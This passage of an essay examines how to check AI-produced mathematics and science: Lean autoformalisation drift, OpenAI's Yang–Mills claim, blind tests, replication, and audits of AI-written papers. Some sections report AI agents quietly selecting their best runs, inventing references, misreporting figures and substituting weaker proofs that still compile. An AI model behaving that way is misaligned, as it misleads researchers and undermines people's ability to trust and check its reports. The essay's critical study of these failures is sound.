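That reply is compatible with the criticism. If there are two proofs, a machine has checked one and people have spent the autumn trying to read the other. A specialist who gets stuck on a line of the manuscript can't keep trying to understand it on the assumption that it is right, because the line could be wrong even if the theorem is true.

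### Why the translation drifts

The mismatches follow from how such a system works when its only goal is code that compiles. It starts with a faithful statement and a written proof, which it uses as a guide to write a proof in Lean. If the checker rejects the Lean proof, the system revises it and tries again until Lean accepts one. No step compares the accepted proof with the written one, so the system can succeed without translating every line. It may instead repair a mistake, swap one argument for another or prove a weaker lemma that happens to be enough.

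If the written proof contains a real error, the loop can end only when the system's formal version departs from it, because a faithful translation of the error would never compile. DeepSeek's training of R1-Zero had a similar weakness, because it rewarded correct answers regardless of the reasoning.

If the accepted Lean proof were translated back into English, someone would have to check that the new text matches the code, which is the same difficulty in reverse, as Bastounis and colleagues point out. The translation would still help readers, who could at least start from a text based on the proof that the machine had checked.

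Specifying more of the proof in advance would probably help more. In the Navier–Stokes project, an AI system that had to prove Lemma 8.6 exactly as written, with m + 4 derivatives, could not have substituted m + 5. The blueprint for Viazovska's sphere-packing proof partly did this, because people had already divided the argument into small steps. A system could still prove each step in its own way, but it could no longer depart from the plan of a 166-page paper. People would have to read the formal statement of every lemma, which is more work than reading one theorem but far less than reading all the code.

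AI systems can also help find mismatches. When Bastounis and colleagues asked Astra whether the code matched Lemma 8.6, it found the extra derivative in under four minutes. Confirming such findings by hand was delicate and took much longer.

Formal proofs differed from written ones before AI was involved. Hales's formal proof of the Kepler conjecture differed from the written proof, but he and his colleagues told their readers that it did.

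### Harder than the halting problem

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no AI system can always translate mathematics faithfully. Their argument starts from the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given computer program will ever stop. In 1936 Alan Turing showed that no program can do this correctly in every case.

A textbook could contain a long list of polynomial equations in n and some other unknowns. The author picks one equation and defines N as the smallest natural number n for which it has no solution in natural numbers. The author then sets r = 1/(N + 1) and remarks that obviously (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is trivial, but the remark makes sense only if N exists. If the equation has a solution for every n, neither N nor r exists.

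To translate the remark faithfully, a translator would first have to find out whether N exists. Suppose it had a magic device that solved the halting problem, so that it could check, for any particular n, whether a search for solutions would ever stop. If some n had no solution, the translator would eventually reach it. But if every n had one, it would go through 0, 1, 2 and so on for ever, without learning that N doesn't exist. Bastounis and colleagues prove that no cleverer method works for every equation once there are at least nine other unknowns. They can make the problem as hard as they like by adding more layers of "for every" and "there exists". They conclude that faithful autoformalisation in general is harder than any problem on a standard scale of difficulty, which counts how many nested limits a computer would need to reach the answer.

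Lean gives no warning when N does not exist. For example, the equation x + y − n = 0 has a solution for every n, namely x = n and y = 0, so there is no N. But a common Lean command for the smallest member of a set returns 0 when the set is empty. Lean would then set N to 0 and r to 1, and accept the formula because (1 + 1)² = 1 + 2 + 1, so the code compiles even though the original remark refers to a number that does not exist.

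The theorem matters less in practice than it may seem to. It rules out a translator that gives the right answer for every possible text, but a practical translator can answer "I don't know". Similarly, the halting problem rules out a perfect detector of endless loops, yet programmers regularly prove that particular programs stop. Finding proofs is also impossible to automate in general, but AI systems have just found some remarkable ones.

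It could also report the problem without solving it. A good referee who read the definition of N would ask the author to prove that N exists, and could see that the proof was missing without knowing whether it does. A translator could do the same, or write the existence of N into the Lean statement as an explicit assumption. The added assumption would change the meaning, as Bastounis and colleagues might object, but readers could see the change. The compile-only loop explains both of their Navier–Stokes examples, and neither comes from an undecidable ambiguity.

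A failure at Meta is better evidence that the problem matters in practice. In spring 2026 the company claimed to have translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations. According to comments that Bastounis and colleagues quote, members of the Lean community soon found that much of it was wrong. Jack McCarthy looked at a book in which Meta claimed to have formalised 56 per cent of the target statements, and he could not find one without a fatal error. Brian Nugent found that in the algebraic geometry folder the system had succeeded only with results that Mathlib already contained. Besides compiling the code, Meta had used other AI systems to check the meaning of the translations, but those systems had missed these errors.

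Axiom's translation of the Stacks Project is a far bigger task of the same kind. According to UA.News' *AxiomMath announces verification of the Stacks Project*, the project's results depend on one another, so the company had to preserve the links between them as well as each definition. A mistranslated definition in a reference library could affect every later theorem that uses it, and the code would still compile.

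### The Yang–Mills announcement

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had proved the existence of quantum Yang–Mills theory. The physics blog post *Yang-Mills Exists* (4gravitons, 2026) explains that physicists have used the theory since 1954 and that it describes three of the four fundamental forces. Its predictions match experiments extremely well, but physicists obtain them through approximations, and nobody had proved that an exact theory lies behind those approximations. Such a proof is the first part of one of the Clay Institute's million-dollar problems. OpenAI did not claim to have solved the second part, which is to prove that the theory has a mass gap, meaning that its lightest particle has a mass above zero.

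According to the announcement, quoted in *Secret Unified Physics Slop*, the model finished a written proof on 9 September, and OpenAI finished formalising it on 16 October. The written version is 1,147 pages long, and the Lean version is about a million lines. OpenAI published neither version but gave both to a committee of five physicists, chaired by the Nobel laureate David Gross. The other members were Michael Douglas, Arthur Jaffe, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov. Jaffe had written the official description of the prize problem with Edward Witten.

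Lean could check the proof, but the committee had to decide whether the formal theorem was about Yang–Mills theory. That is much harder than recognising the Riemann hypothesis, because physicists have no agreed definition of a quantum field theory. Peter Woit of Columbia University made this point in *Formalization of QFT?*, about an earlier Lean project on a "free" field, whose particles never affect one another. That project used a definition based on probability and five axioms, while another well-known definition uses a set of functions with their own axioms. Showing that the free field satisfies the first definition takes a great deal of work, but showing that it satisfies the second takes little. The 4gravitons blogger had expected Yang–Mills to take longer to solve because a solution would have to persuade people that one particular approach was adequate.

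In its second statement in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), the committee reported on 3 November that it was checking whether the definitions and problem statements matched the standard ones, and whether the Lean proof agreed with the written one. A week later it said it was satisfied and released the Lean code. It withheld the written proof, which it did "not claim to fully understand", according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. The committee was therefore vouching mainly for the statement of the theorem. People who don't fully understand a written proof can compare its main claims with the code, but they can hardly confirm that both follow the same argument.

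On 25 November the committee disclosed that the statement had also needed work. Douglas and colleagues wrote that the formal theorem OpenAI first offered as a test was "a bit too weak" to show that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. They devised stronger tests, which the submission passed. They also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work the construction builds on. After criticism of the secrecy, they released all the remaining material that day and marked it as unassessed.

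A theorem of this kind would be too weak if it stated only that some quantum field theory in four dimensions satisfies the standard axioms. The free field has long been known to satisfy them, so the theorem would be true but would establish nothing about Yang–Mills theory. A stronger statement has to tie the object in the proof to the equations that Yang and Mills wrote down. OpenAI's first version presumably came much closer to doing this, since the committee called it only a bit too weak. But Lean had accepted it, and it took specialists to see that something was missing.

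According to Head Topics' *Leading Physicists Reject OpenAI's Yang-Mills Claim*, physicist Vishnu Jejjala of the University of the Witwatersrand said the result showed that language models can carry out long technical arguments when people have fixed the target and written down the criteria. But in this case the committee had to finish writing down the criteria after the proof existed.

### What kind of existence?

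Woit accepted that OpenAI had proved something, but objected that it was not half of the prize problem. The problem's official description excludes proofs of "weak existence" by compactness, unless the proof uses other techniques to establish properties of the limit, such as the axioms and a mass gap. Woit said that OpenAI had produced this sort of proof without establishing a mass gap or anything comparable.

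Compactness is a way of proving that a limit exists without identifying it. Any infinite list of numbers between 0 and 1 must bunch up somewhere, so you can always pick out infinitely many of them, in order, that approach a limit. But the limit may depend on the choice. From 0, 1, 0, 1, … you can pick out the 0s, whose limit is 0, or the 1s, whose limit is 1. The limit may also lack a property that every number in the list has. For example, the numbers 1, 1/2, 1/3, … are all positive, but their limit is 0.

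Physicists can build a field theory in a similar way, by replacing the numbers with approximate versions of the theory in larger and larger boxes and on finer and finer grids. Compactness can show that some of these versions approach a limit. It doesn't show that there is only one limit, or that the limit keeps the features that made the theory interesting. The limit has lost those features before. *Formalization of QFT?* notes that, for one simpler kind of field in four dimensions, mathematicians have proved that the method can only produce a free field. According to Head Topics, the paper with OpenAI's code states that it does not prove that the infinite-volume limit is unique.

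In its statement of 25 November, the committee answered the complaints about secrecy but not this objection. Its stronger tests are relevant because they concern what the limit is, not just whether it exists. A defender of OpenAI could argue that these tests meet the exception in the official rule. Woit could answer that the rule gives a mass gap as an example of what is needed, and that nobody has proved one. The dispute therefore depends on how much the tests establish about the limit. Jaffe, who helped write the rule and sat on the committee, would be well placed to explain that.

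The result could be important even if Woit is right about the prize. *Secret Unified Physics Slop* quotes a passage in which Jaffe and Witten wrote that constructing the theory even in a finite space would be a major breakthrough, and that known methods didn't suggest how to extend the construction to infinite space. According to Mint, Witten called OpenAI's proof a "very important milestone", though he thought it unlikely to change how physicists work. He also said that this approach had been available since the 1980s, when Tadeusz Balaban developed the techniques behind the proof, and that ten people like Balaban would have finished the work by the 1990s.

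OpenAI's broader claims are less well established. The announcement also covered quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the strong force between quarks, and what OpenAI called a unified completion of the Standard Model, the accepted theory of the known particles and of every force but gravity. KITP's *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group*, from the institute in Santa Barbara where Gross works, describes pure Yang–Mills theory as a "subproblem" of these results. When the committee released the material on 25 November, its assessments of the chromodynamics and Standard Model claims were still incomplete.

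Woit found nothing in the chromodynamics material about the features physicists most want to derive, such as the fact that quarks never appear alone. The supposed completion of the Standard Model is a theory called SU(5), and according to Woit the manuscript's version has no Higgs field, which gives particles their masses in the Standard Model. If he is right, the theorem might be sound and still not be about a completion of the Standard Model.

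### What people still have to read

Someone who wants to rely on a machine-checked theorem has to read its statement and every definition the statement depends on, stopping only at a library that other people have checked. The reading can be a few lines, as it was for the Riemann hypothesis, or 5,600 lines, as it was for the classification of finite simple groups. Anyone who also wants to rely on the written proof has to compare its lemmas with the formal ones.

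According to Reservoir, people own and review the roadmap for Tau Ceti, the AI-generated library behind the formal classification. The roadmap is mostly ordinary text with a small amount of Lean. AI systems own the rest of the code, and other AI systems review it. This saves people a great deal of work, but it is risky if the AI-owned code contains definitions that a major theorem depends on, because the kernel rejects bad proofs but not bad definitions. People should therefore own the definitions, even if they never look at the proofs.

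People can also test definitions that are too long to judge by reading. Someone who isn't sure about a formal definition of a prime number can ask for proofs that 2, 3 and 5 satisfy it and that 1 and 9 don't. The Yang–Mills committee did something similar with its stronger tests. A machine can check each proof, but people have to think of tests that a wrong definition would fail. The five physicists took two weeks to settle one theorem.

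The announcement needs to be worded as carefully as the code. Alpöge's library covers the Riemann hypothesis and some relatives of the zeta function named after the mathematician Dirichlet. iXBT.com's *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) points out that it does not cover wider classes of functions, so a headline about "all" generalisations of the hypothesis would go beyond what Lean checked. His proof avoided the trouble over translation only because there was no full written proof to compare with the code. Once he or someone else writes one, readers will have to ask whether it describes the proof that Lean accepted.

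Some words in an announcement have no formal counterpart. No Lean file can establish that SU(5) completes the Standard Model, because that depends on whether the theory agrees with experiment. According to Woit, even the simplest version with a Higgs field disagrees with experiment.

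## How can results be checked in sciences that have no formal proofs?

Physicists judge a theory such as SU(5) by measurement, and measurements can go wrong in ways that no proof checker would detect. In September 2011, physicists on the OPERA experiment in Italy announced that neutrinos from CERN, 730 kilometres away, were arriving about 60 nanoseconds sooner than light would. The statistics were strong, and a program could have confirmed every step of the calculation, but a loose fibre-optic cable had upset the timing. In March 2012, physicists on ICARUS, another experiment in the same underground laboratory, reported that neutrinos from the same beam travelled no faster than light.

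Unlike a formal proof, which starts from axioms, an empirical claim starts from events that somebody has to measure, control and interpret. Suppose an AI system reports that a compound slows the growth of tumour cells by blocking a certain protein. Its data show 40 cells in the treated dish and 100 in the untreated one. A program can confirm that the statistics follow from those numbers, but it can't determine from them whether the camera missed cells at the edge of a dish or whether the treated dish stood in a colder part of the incubator. Even if the compound did slow the cells, it may have done so by poisoning them rather than by blocking the protein. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026) gives this as the reason the strongest claims of autonomous discovery have come from mathematics and computation, where a machine can check the result, and not from physics, chemistry or biology.

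Scientists rely on tests that a wrong claim would probably fail. Some of these tests work even when nobody understands how the claim came about.

### Predicting answers that nobody has published

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what it does. Finding the shape by experiment can take months or years, so biologists have long wanted to predict it from the protein's amino acid sequence. Since 1994 they have tested prediction methods in a contest called CASP, held every two years. Experimenters give the organisers the sequences of proteins whose shapes they have found or will soon find but have not published. Teams send in predictions, and independent assessors compare them with the experimental shapes without knowing who made each prediction.

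The main score is the percentage of amino acids that a prediction places within a set distance of their correct positions, averaged over distances of 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). If those percentages are 60, 85, 95 and 100, the score is 85. In 2020 AlphaFold 2, a neural network from Google DeepMind, reached a median of 92.4, and the organisers regard a score of about 90 as comparable to an experiment. Nobody could explain how the network's millions of weights led to a particular shape, but it could not have looked up the answers or produced so many good ones by luck.

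Scoring predictions takes little time or money. Obtaining new answers to score them against takes more of both. CASP gets most of its answers from researchers who were doing the experiments anyway, but a round still takes most of a year. Researchers who build their own test from existing data save time but risk leakage, in which information about the answers reaches the model during training. For example, if scans of the same patient appear in both the training and test data, a model can score well by recognising the patient. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) cites a survey that documented leakage in seventeen scientific fields.

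A blind test also establishes accuracy only for cases like those in the test. In 2023 Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared AlphaFold's predictions with the raw data from crystals. Many matched closely, but some differed even where AlphaFold's confidence score was very high. Some proteins can switch between two shapes, and AlphaFold usually predicts only one. In 2025 Masters, Mahmoud and Lill examined newer networks, including AlphaFold 3, which also predict where a small molecule will attach to a protein. They replaced the amino acids that held the molecule with others that couldn't, and the networks often still predicted that it would attach in the same place. This suggests that the networks had partly memorised where such molecules usually go. Assessors can score a blind test without understanding the network, but designing this experiment required an understanding of chemistry.

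### A circuit with no visible plan

Some results are devices, which people can test by switching them on. Chips that handle very fast radio signals need small metal structures to steer and combine the waves. Engineers normally start from a shape they understand, such as a coil, and adjust its size. In 2024 Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton University, with colleagues at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, described a method that starts from the required behaviour instead. It divides the metal layer into small squares, each either filled or empty. Even a grid of 20 by 20 squares allows 2⁴⁰⁰ layouts, or about 10¹²⁰. A neural network trained to predict how a layout will affect the waves makes it possible to search among them in minutes.

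The chip layouts look like random blots, and Sengupta has said that people can't really understand them, but his group had chips made and measured them. An instrument sends a known signal into one connection and records what comes out of the others, so an engineer can test a chip without understanding its layout. Checking is easier here than in protein folding because the laws that govern the waves have been known since the nineteenth century. A conventional simulator, independent of the neural network, can check a layout before anyone spends months and a lot of money manufacturing it.

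The engineers still don't know why the arrangement works, so they can't foresee what would break it. Someone who understands a coil can estimate what will happen if the chip warms up or the metal comes out slightly too thick. With a blot, they have to simulate or measure each of those conditions. Physicists have explained some AI-designed experiments afterwards, but the measurements don't depend on those explanations.

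Recipes can be checked in the same way. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* describes a project in which an OpenAI agent directed robots at the company Ginkgo Bioworks through more than 36,000 reactions to find a cheaper way to make proteins without living cells. The team reported costs 40 per cent below a published benchmark. Another laboratory could test that claim by following the recipe and adding up the costs.

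### Repeating the work

The easiest kind of repetition is to run the original analysis again on the original data. AI systems are getting fairly good at this. In *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026), an AI system reproduced 1,299 of 1,695 numerical claims from 20 papers, or 76.6 per cent. Rebuilding a study from its published claims is harder. In *PAPERBENCHX*, Wu, Tu and colleagues (2026) gave ten AI agents 93 such tasks from 12 areas of research, and the best agent fully succeeded in 13.98 per cent of them. A failed attempt may therefore mean only that the agent wasn't good enough. A successful one shows that the numbers follow from the data, but OPERA's numbers also followed from its data and its result was still wrong.

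To test the data, someone has to repeat the experiment. They need exact instructions, but they don't have to understand why the experiment works. The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology, which reported its results in 2021, set out to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent papers and completed 50 in eight years. None of the 193 was described fully enough in its paper to be repeated without asking the authors. Automated laboratories could provide fuller descriptions, since a robot can log every step. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes how a robot scientist called Eve tested published claims in cancer biology, and proposes automating replication more widely because people can confirm only a small fraction of the literature.

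But a robot that repeats its own experiment also repeats its own faults. ICARUS could expose OPERA's mistake because it had its own detector and timing equipment. Particle physicists built two large general-purpose detectors at CERN's collider, run by separate teams of thousands of people, partly so that each could check the other. A separate instrument is the most expensive safeguard and can take decades to set up, though one that already exists can check a result within months, as ICARUS did. Neither group needs to understand the other's method, but each must understand its own instrument well enough to find a fault like OPERA's loose cable. If both let the same AI model design their analysis, they may share its mistakes, much as two Lean checkers with a common design shared a bug.

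Preregistration guards against false positives that come from trying many analyses. Someone who tries 20 independent analyses of a false hypothesis, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false positive, has a 64 per cent chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of getting at least one. Researchers who preregister a study write down their hypothesis, the data they will use and their method of analysis before they see the results. This takes a few days at most, not counting the experiment itself. Preregistration suits opaque methods well, because researchers can register a machine's prediction without knowing the reasons for it.

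AI agents can run 20 analyses in a morning. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which agents trained many nearly identical models, submitted the best result for each dataset, and mentioned this only in passing or not at all. When the person studying the agents removed the improper selection, little of the claimed improvement remained.

### What share of positive results is true?

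Suppose scientists test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 10 per cent are true. Their test detects 80 per cent of true effects (its statistical power) and has a 5 per cent false-positive rate. It flags 80 of the 100 true hypotheses and 45 of the 900 false ones, so 80 of the 125 positive results, or 64 per cent, are true.

Now suppose that machines propose 10,000 hypotheses and only 1 per cent are true. There are still 100 true ones to find, but far more false ones to weed out:

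| | 1,000 hypotheses, 10% true | 10,000 hypotheses, 1% true |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 80 | 80 |
| False positives | 45 | 495 |
| Share of positives that are true | 64% | 14% |
| Share still true after each positive passes a second, independent test | 97% | 72% |

The second test helps a lot, but scientists have to run it 575 times instead of 125. They could instead make the first test stricter, lowering its false-positive rate from 5 to about 0.45 per cent to get back to 64 per cent. Keeping the same power would then take roughly 70 per cent more data for each of the 10,000 tests in a standard comparison of two averages.

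If scientists test the machines' 10,000 hypotheses as well as the original 1,000, they get 160 true positives and 540 false ones. They make twice as many real discoveries, but only 23 per cent of the positive results are true. Machines could also raise that share by proposing hypotheses that are more likely to be true. If 20 per cent of the original 1,000 had been true, 80 per cent of the positive results would have been true.

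A second test will usually catch a false positive that arose by chance, but a flawed method of measurement can pass the same false claim every time.

### The A-Lab's new materials

In November 2023 a team at Berkeley announced that its automated laboratory, the A-Lab, had made 41 new materials in 17 days, out of 58 attempted. Robots mixed powders, heated them and took X-ray patterns of the products. An algorithm compared each pattern with the one expected from the target material and decided whether the synthesis had worked.

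X-rays scattered by a powder form a series of peaks, whose positions and heights depend on how the atoms are arranged. But different arrangements can give the same peaks, so even an excellent match with a material's predicted peaks doesn't prove that the material is there. In ordinary salt, for example, potassium atoms can replace some of the sodium atoms at random, which gives a disordered mixture that chemists already know. If the two elements instead alternated in a regular pattern, the result might count as a new compound. When two elements have similar numbers of electrons, chemists may not be able to tell order from disorder using X-rays.

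In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined all the claimed materials and concluded that none was new. They thought about two-thirds were probably disordered versions that chemists already knew. They argue that anyone who claims a new material must look for evidence against the claim as well as for it. Someone who combines elements X, Y and Z hoping to make XYZ should first ask whether a mixture of XY and YZ would explain the pattern. Here too, checking required knowledge of the subject, since only a chemist would know which alternatives were plausible.

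Gerbrand Ceder, who runs the A-Lab, replied to early criticism in December 2023. As Chemistry World reports, he offered further data and granted that a person could analyse the samples better, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. About two years later, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues corrected the A-Lab paper. In *Author Correction*, they explain that "new" had meant new to their prediction platform and not necessarily to science. They reanalysed the patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of the 40 reported successes, while the other four were inconclusive. They also removed a compound from the discussion because it had been included in the training data by mistake.

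The claim to have found dozens of materials unknown to science no longer stands, but the two sides still disagree about what the robots made. Leeman and colleagues think the algorithm misidentified most of the samples, while Szymanski and colleagues think it got at least nine in ten right. Reading the same X-ray patterns a third time seems unlikely to settle this, but a different measurement might, such as neutron scattering, which can distinguish some elements that are hard to tell apart with X-rays.

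The A-Lab did the work in 17 days, but correcting the record took about two years. According to Scientific American, the lab now works at roughly 100 times the speed of a human researcher, but people still have to verify and interpret what it produces. The team is installing a furnace that will monitor reactions as they happen. Until now, the team has known only the starting materials and the final products.

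### AI agents that carry out whole studies

Several teams audited AI-written research papers in 2026, mostly in computing, where an auditor can rerun the experiment. In *ScientistOne*, Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) examined 75 papers by five AI systems, including their own. Among the other four, the worst system had invented 21 per cent of its references. When the auditors reran the code, the reported score held up in 42 to 92 per cent of papers, depending on the system, and the description of the method matched the program in 20 to 80 per cent. The team's own system did best overall, but the team had also designed the audit.

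Alfaqeeh and colleagues studied 135 papers that nine AI agents had written on open research problems, of which only 21 had passed an integrity check by an AI judge. In a sample of 256 numerical claims that they labelled by hand, about four in five of the unsupported numbers existed in the agent's files but came from the wrong experiment, measure or run. For example, one paper reported a score of 25.39 for a program that actually scored 22.79, because the higher number belonged to another version of the program. Checking only whether a number appears somewhere in the files would miss nearly all of these errors. The overall failure rate is less certain, because a second AI judge passed twice as many papers as the first in a sample of 30.

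Readers can seldom spot such errors from the paper alone. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites an experiment in which auditors judged a balanced set of sound and flawed AI-produced studies. They were right 53.7 per cent of the time when they saw only the manuscript, barely better than chance, and 81.5 per cent of the time when they also had the files from the work. Readers therefore have to take much of an AI-produced paper on trust if it is published without its code, data and logs.

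Files show where a number came from, but not whether the experiment was sound or what the result means. AI systems seem to be weakest at interpreting results. *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that analyses scientific data and reads about 1,500 papers in a typical run. Experts checked 102 statements from three of its reports. They could confirm 85.5 per cent of the statements from data analysis and 82.1 per cent of those from the literature, but only 57.9 per cent of those that combined the two into an interpretation. These are the developers' own figures, from a small sample.

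Outsiders can test an interpretation by comparing it with a null model, a deliberately uninformative alternative. If an AI system claims that 12 particular genes predict how long patients survive, outsiders can check how well 12 randomly chosen genes predict it. *When AI Does Science* (2025) applied simple tests like this to three radiation biology hypotheses proposed by the AI system Kosmos, and concluded that such systems are promising but need auditing.

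Another approach is to examine how an agent reasons. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran agents more than 25,000 times across eight fields, on tasks such as working out the structure of a molecule. The agent collected evidence and then ignored it in 68 per cent of the records, and revised a belief after evidence had refuted it in only 26 per cent. An agent can still reach the right answer this way, so a test of final answers would not reveal this problem. But the agents ran on models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which were old by the end of 2026, and Sonnet 4.5 also labelled the records. A written record may also leave out some of the reasoning, as GPT-6 Astra's short notes suggest.

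Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) made the most careful assessment of complete studies in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers about AI, whose answers the agents could not look up, and gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when the data a model receives no longer resemble its training data. The agents had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers, and had spent months on the same questions, then graded the results.

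The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing computers that kept crashing. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented data to make a result look better. But the agents tested promising ideas on small or artificial datasets and gave up too soon. One agent tried a handful of signals from inside a model, found that none worked, and inferred that no such signal could. That conclusion would not follow even if every number in the paper were accurate. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called the inference "a huge leap".

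AI reviewers had pointed out many of the same faults while the agents were working, but they made so many minor complaints alongside them that the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. The reviewers also found the papers hard to read, even after Kirgis and colleagues had asked the agents to rewrite their inscrutable first versions.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that a machine had written them and may have preferred their own approach. A second attempt at one question, with GPT-5.6 Sol, went wrong in much the same way, so the problem wasn't limited to one model. Stronger models have come out since, and these results may not hold for them. The checking method will stay useful longer, but it is hard to apply because it needs an unpublished answer, as CASP does, and experts willing to spend days on each paper.

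### The dispute over Anthropic's enzyme

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced the discovery of a pattern of repeated DNA beside the gene for an unusual enzyme (*Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats*, 2026). Scientists first noticed CRISPR, the basis of a widely used gene-editing method, as an odd repeat of this kind. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 950 agents spent 21 hours searching a huge database for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. They picked out 3,500 and narrowed these to the 20 most interesting, and one agent noticed the repeats.

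Anyone with the sequences can check that they contain the repeats, but Anthropic acknowledges that it doesn't know what the repeats do. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, wrote that he suspected a new mechanism for editing genes. Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota found the results very interesting but preliminary, and pointed out that they don't demonstrate gene editing. The work had not been peer reviewed.

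A few days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had recently finished his doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, said the finding was essentially his own. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that he had worked on the system for four years without publishing, and that his team had been sharing its research with Claude. He worried that Claude had been trained on this material, which Anthropic denied.

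The dispute is mainly about credit, but it also affects how much the announcement adds to the evidence. If Claude found the pattern without help, two groups have reached the same result independently, which is a replication of sorts. If Claude had learned of it from Mestre's team, there is only one finding, and the search is much weaker evidence of what the agents can discover on their own. Outsiders can't tell which is true without access to the training data. They can repeat the search with a model whose training ended before Mestre's team began using Claude, but that model might fail because it is less capable.

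To learn what the enzyme does, which neither answer would reveal, someone has to put the genes into living cells, disable the enzyme and the repeats one at a time, and see what changes.

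## Can people extract usable ideas from machine-made results?

An engineer who measures one of Sengupta's blot-like chips can confirm that it works, but doesn't get an idea to use in a different device. Some researchers try to avoid this by making an AI system search for something small enough to read. Others let the system work without that limit and try to extract something readable afterwards. Both groups want something people can understand and reuse, such as a short program, a formula or a simplified diagram.

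### Programs instead of answers

In the card game Set, every card has four features, such as colour and shape, and each feature comes in three versions. Three cards make a set if, for each feature, they are all the same or all different. You can lay out at most 20 of the 81 cards without a set among them. Mathematicians also try to find this maximum for imaginary decks with more features, which they call the cap set problem. A deck with eight features has 3⁸ = 6,561 cards, and until 2023 the largest known collection without a set had 496.

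A team at Google DeepMind then found one with 512, using a system called FunSearch. A bare list of those cards would have 4,096 entries and teach a reader very little. FunSearch instead looked for a short program that generates the list. People wrote the fixed part, which goes through the deck in order of priority and keeps every card that doesn't complete a set. A language model wrote only the function that gives each card its priority, in a loop:

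1. FunSearch shows the model some of the best functions so far and asks for a better one.
2. It runs the new function and counts the cards in the resulting collection.
3. It stores the function with its score and starts again.

Most of the model's suggestions are useless, but this does no harm because the count exposes them.

The team also found a usable idea by reading the programs. In a related construction, they noticed that the function treated its twelve coordinates as four groups of three, and that rotating the entries within a group made no difference. Nobody had asked for this symmetry, but by searching only for constructions that had it, the team could handle larger cases. The largest collection without a set grows by roughly a constant factor with each extra feature, and the new constructions raised the proven minimum for that factor slightly, from 2.2180 to 2.2202.

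In 2025 DeepMind introduced AlphaEvolve, which can rewrite whole programs. The user supplies a description of the problem, a naive first program and an evaluator that scores each attempt (*Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, 2026). According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), the system balances a program's score against variety in features such as length and complexity. It can therefore keep a short program alongside a longer one that scores better, but the final program may still be long.

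What people can learn from the winning program also depends on what it does. Multiplying two 4 × 4 tables of numbers takes 64 multiplications by the school method and 49 by a method from 1969. AlphaEvolve found a method that needs 48 and works for complex numbers. But the program it evolved searches for such methods. Someone who reads the program learns how to search, while the method it found is a large table of coefficients that doesn't show why 48 multiplications are enough.

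A program that has to build the answer directly for every size of problem is more informative than one that searches for an answer at a single size, because it must contain the pattern. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), whose authors include Tao and Gómez-Serrano, applied AlphaEvolve to 67 problems, using both kinds of program. Tao later took the starting idea for a construction in finite geometry from AlphaEvolve's output and wrote the proof himself.

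The method needs an evaluator that scores attempts quickly, so it suits constructions better than theories. The evaluator can also be hard to write. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* reports that experts spent many months discovering the hidden constraints that would steer AlphaEvolve towards valid solutions.

Other groups have since built their own versions of AlphaEvolve. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on 5 of 9 benchmarks, and *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) lists another, EvoX, from March 2026. But benchmark scores don't measure whether anyone learned something from the programs these systems produced.

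### Short formulas

Symbolic regression searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers, such as measurements or the outputs of a trained network. *DeSyR* (2026) describes each candidate formula as a tree, with variables and constants at its tips and operations such as addition where its branches meet. The search program starts with many candidates, alters and combines the better ones, and repeats. A formula's length is usually the number of items in its tree. *The Physics Behind ML-based Quark-Gluon Taggers* (2025) gives 3x + a a length of five, counting three quantities (3, x and a) and two operations (multiplication and addition).

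Suppose the program has to predict how long a planet takes to circle the Sun (T, in years) from its distance (a, where the Earth's distance is 1). The data are 1 and 1 for the Earth, 1.52 and 1.88 for Mars, 5.20 and 11.86 for Jupiter, and 9.54 and 29.46 for Saturn. Here are four candidates:

| Length | Formula | Average error in years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | T = a | 6.7 |
| 3 | T = 3.09a | 2.3 |
| 4 | T = a√a | 0.004 |
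| 5 | T = 3.44a − 3.35 | 0.9 |

The last formula is longer and less accurate than a√a, so the program can discard it. The other three form a Pareto frontier, because each can be made more accurate only by making it longer.

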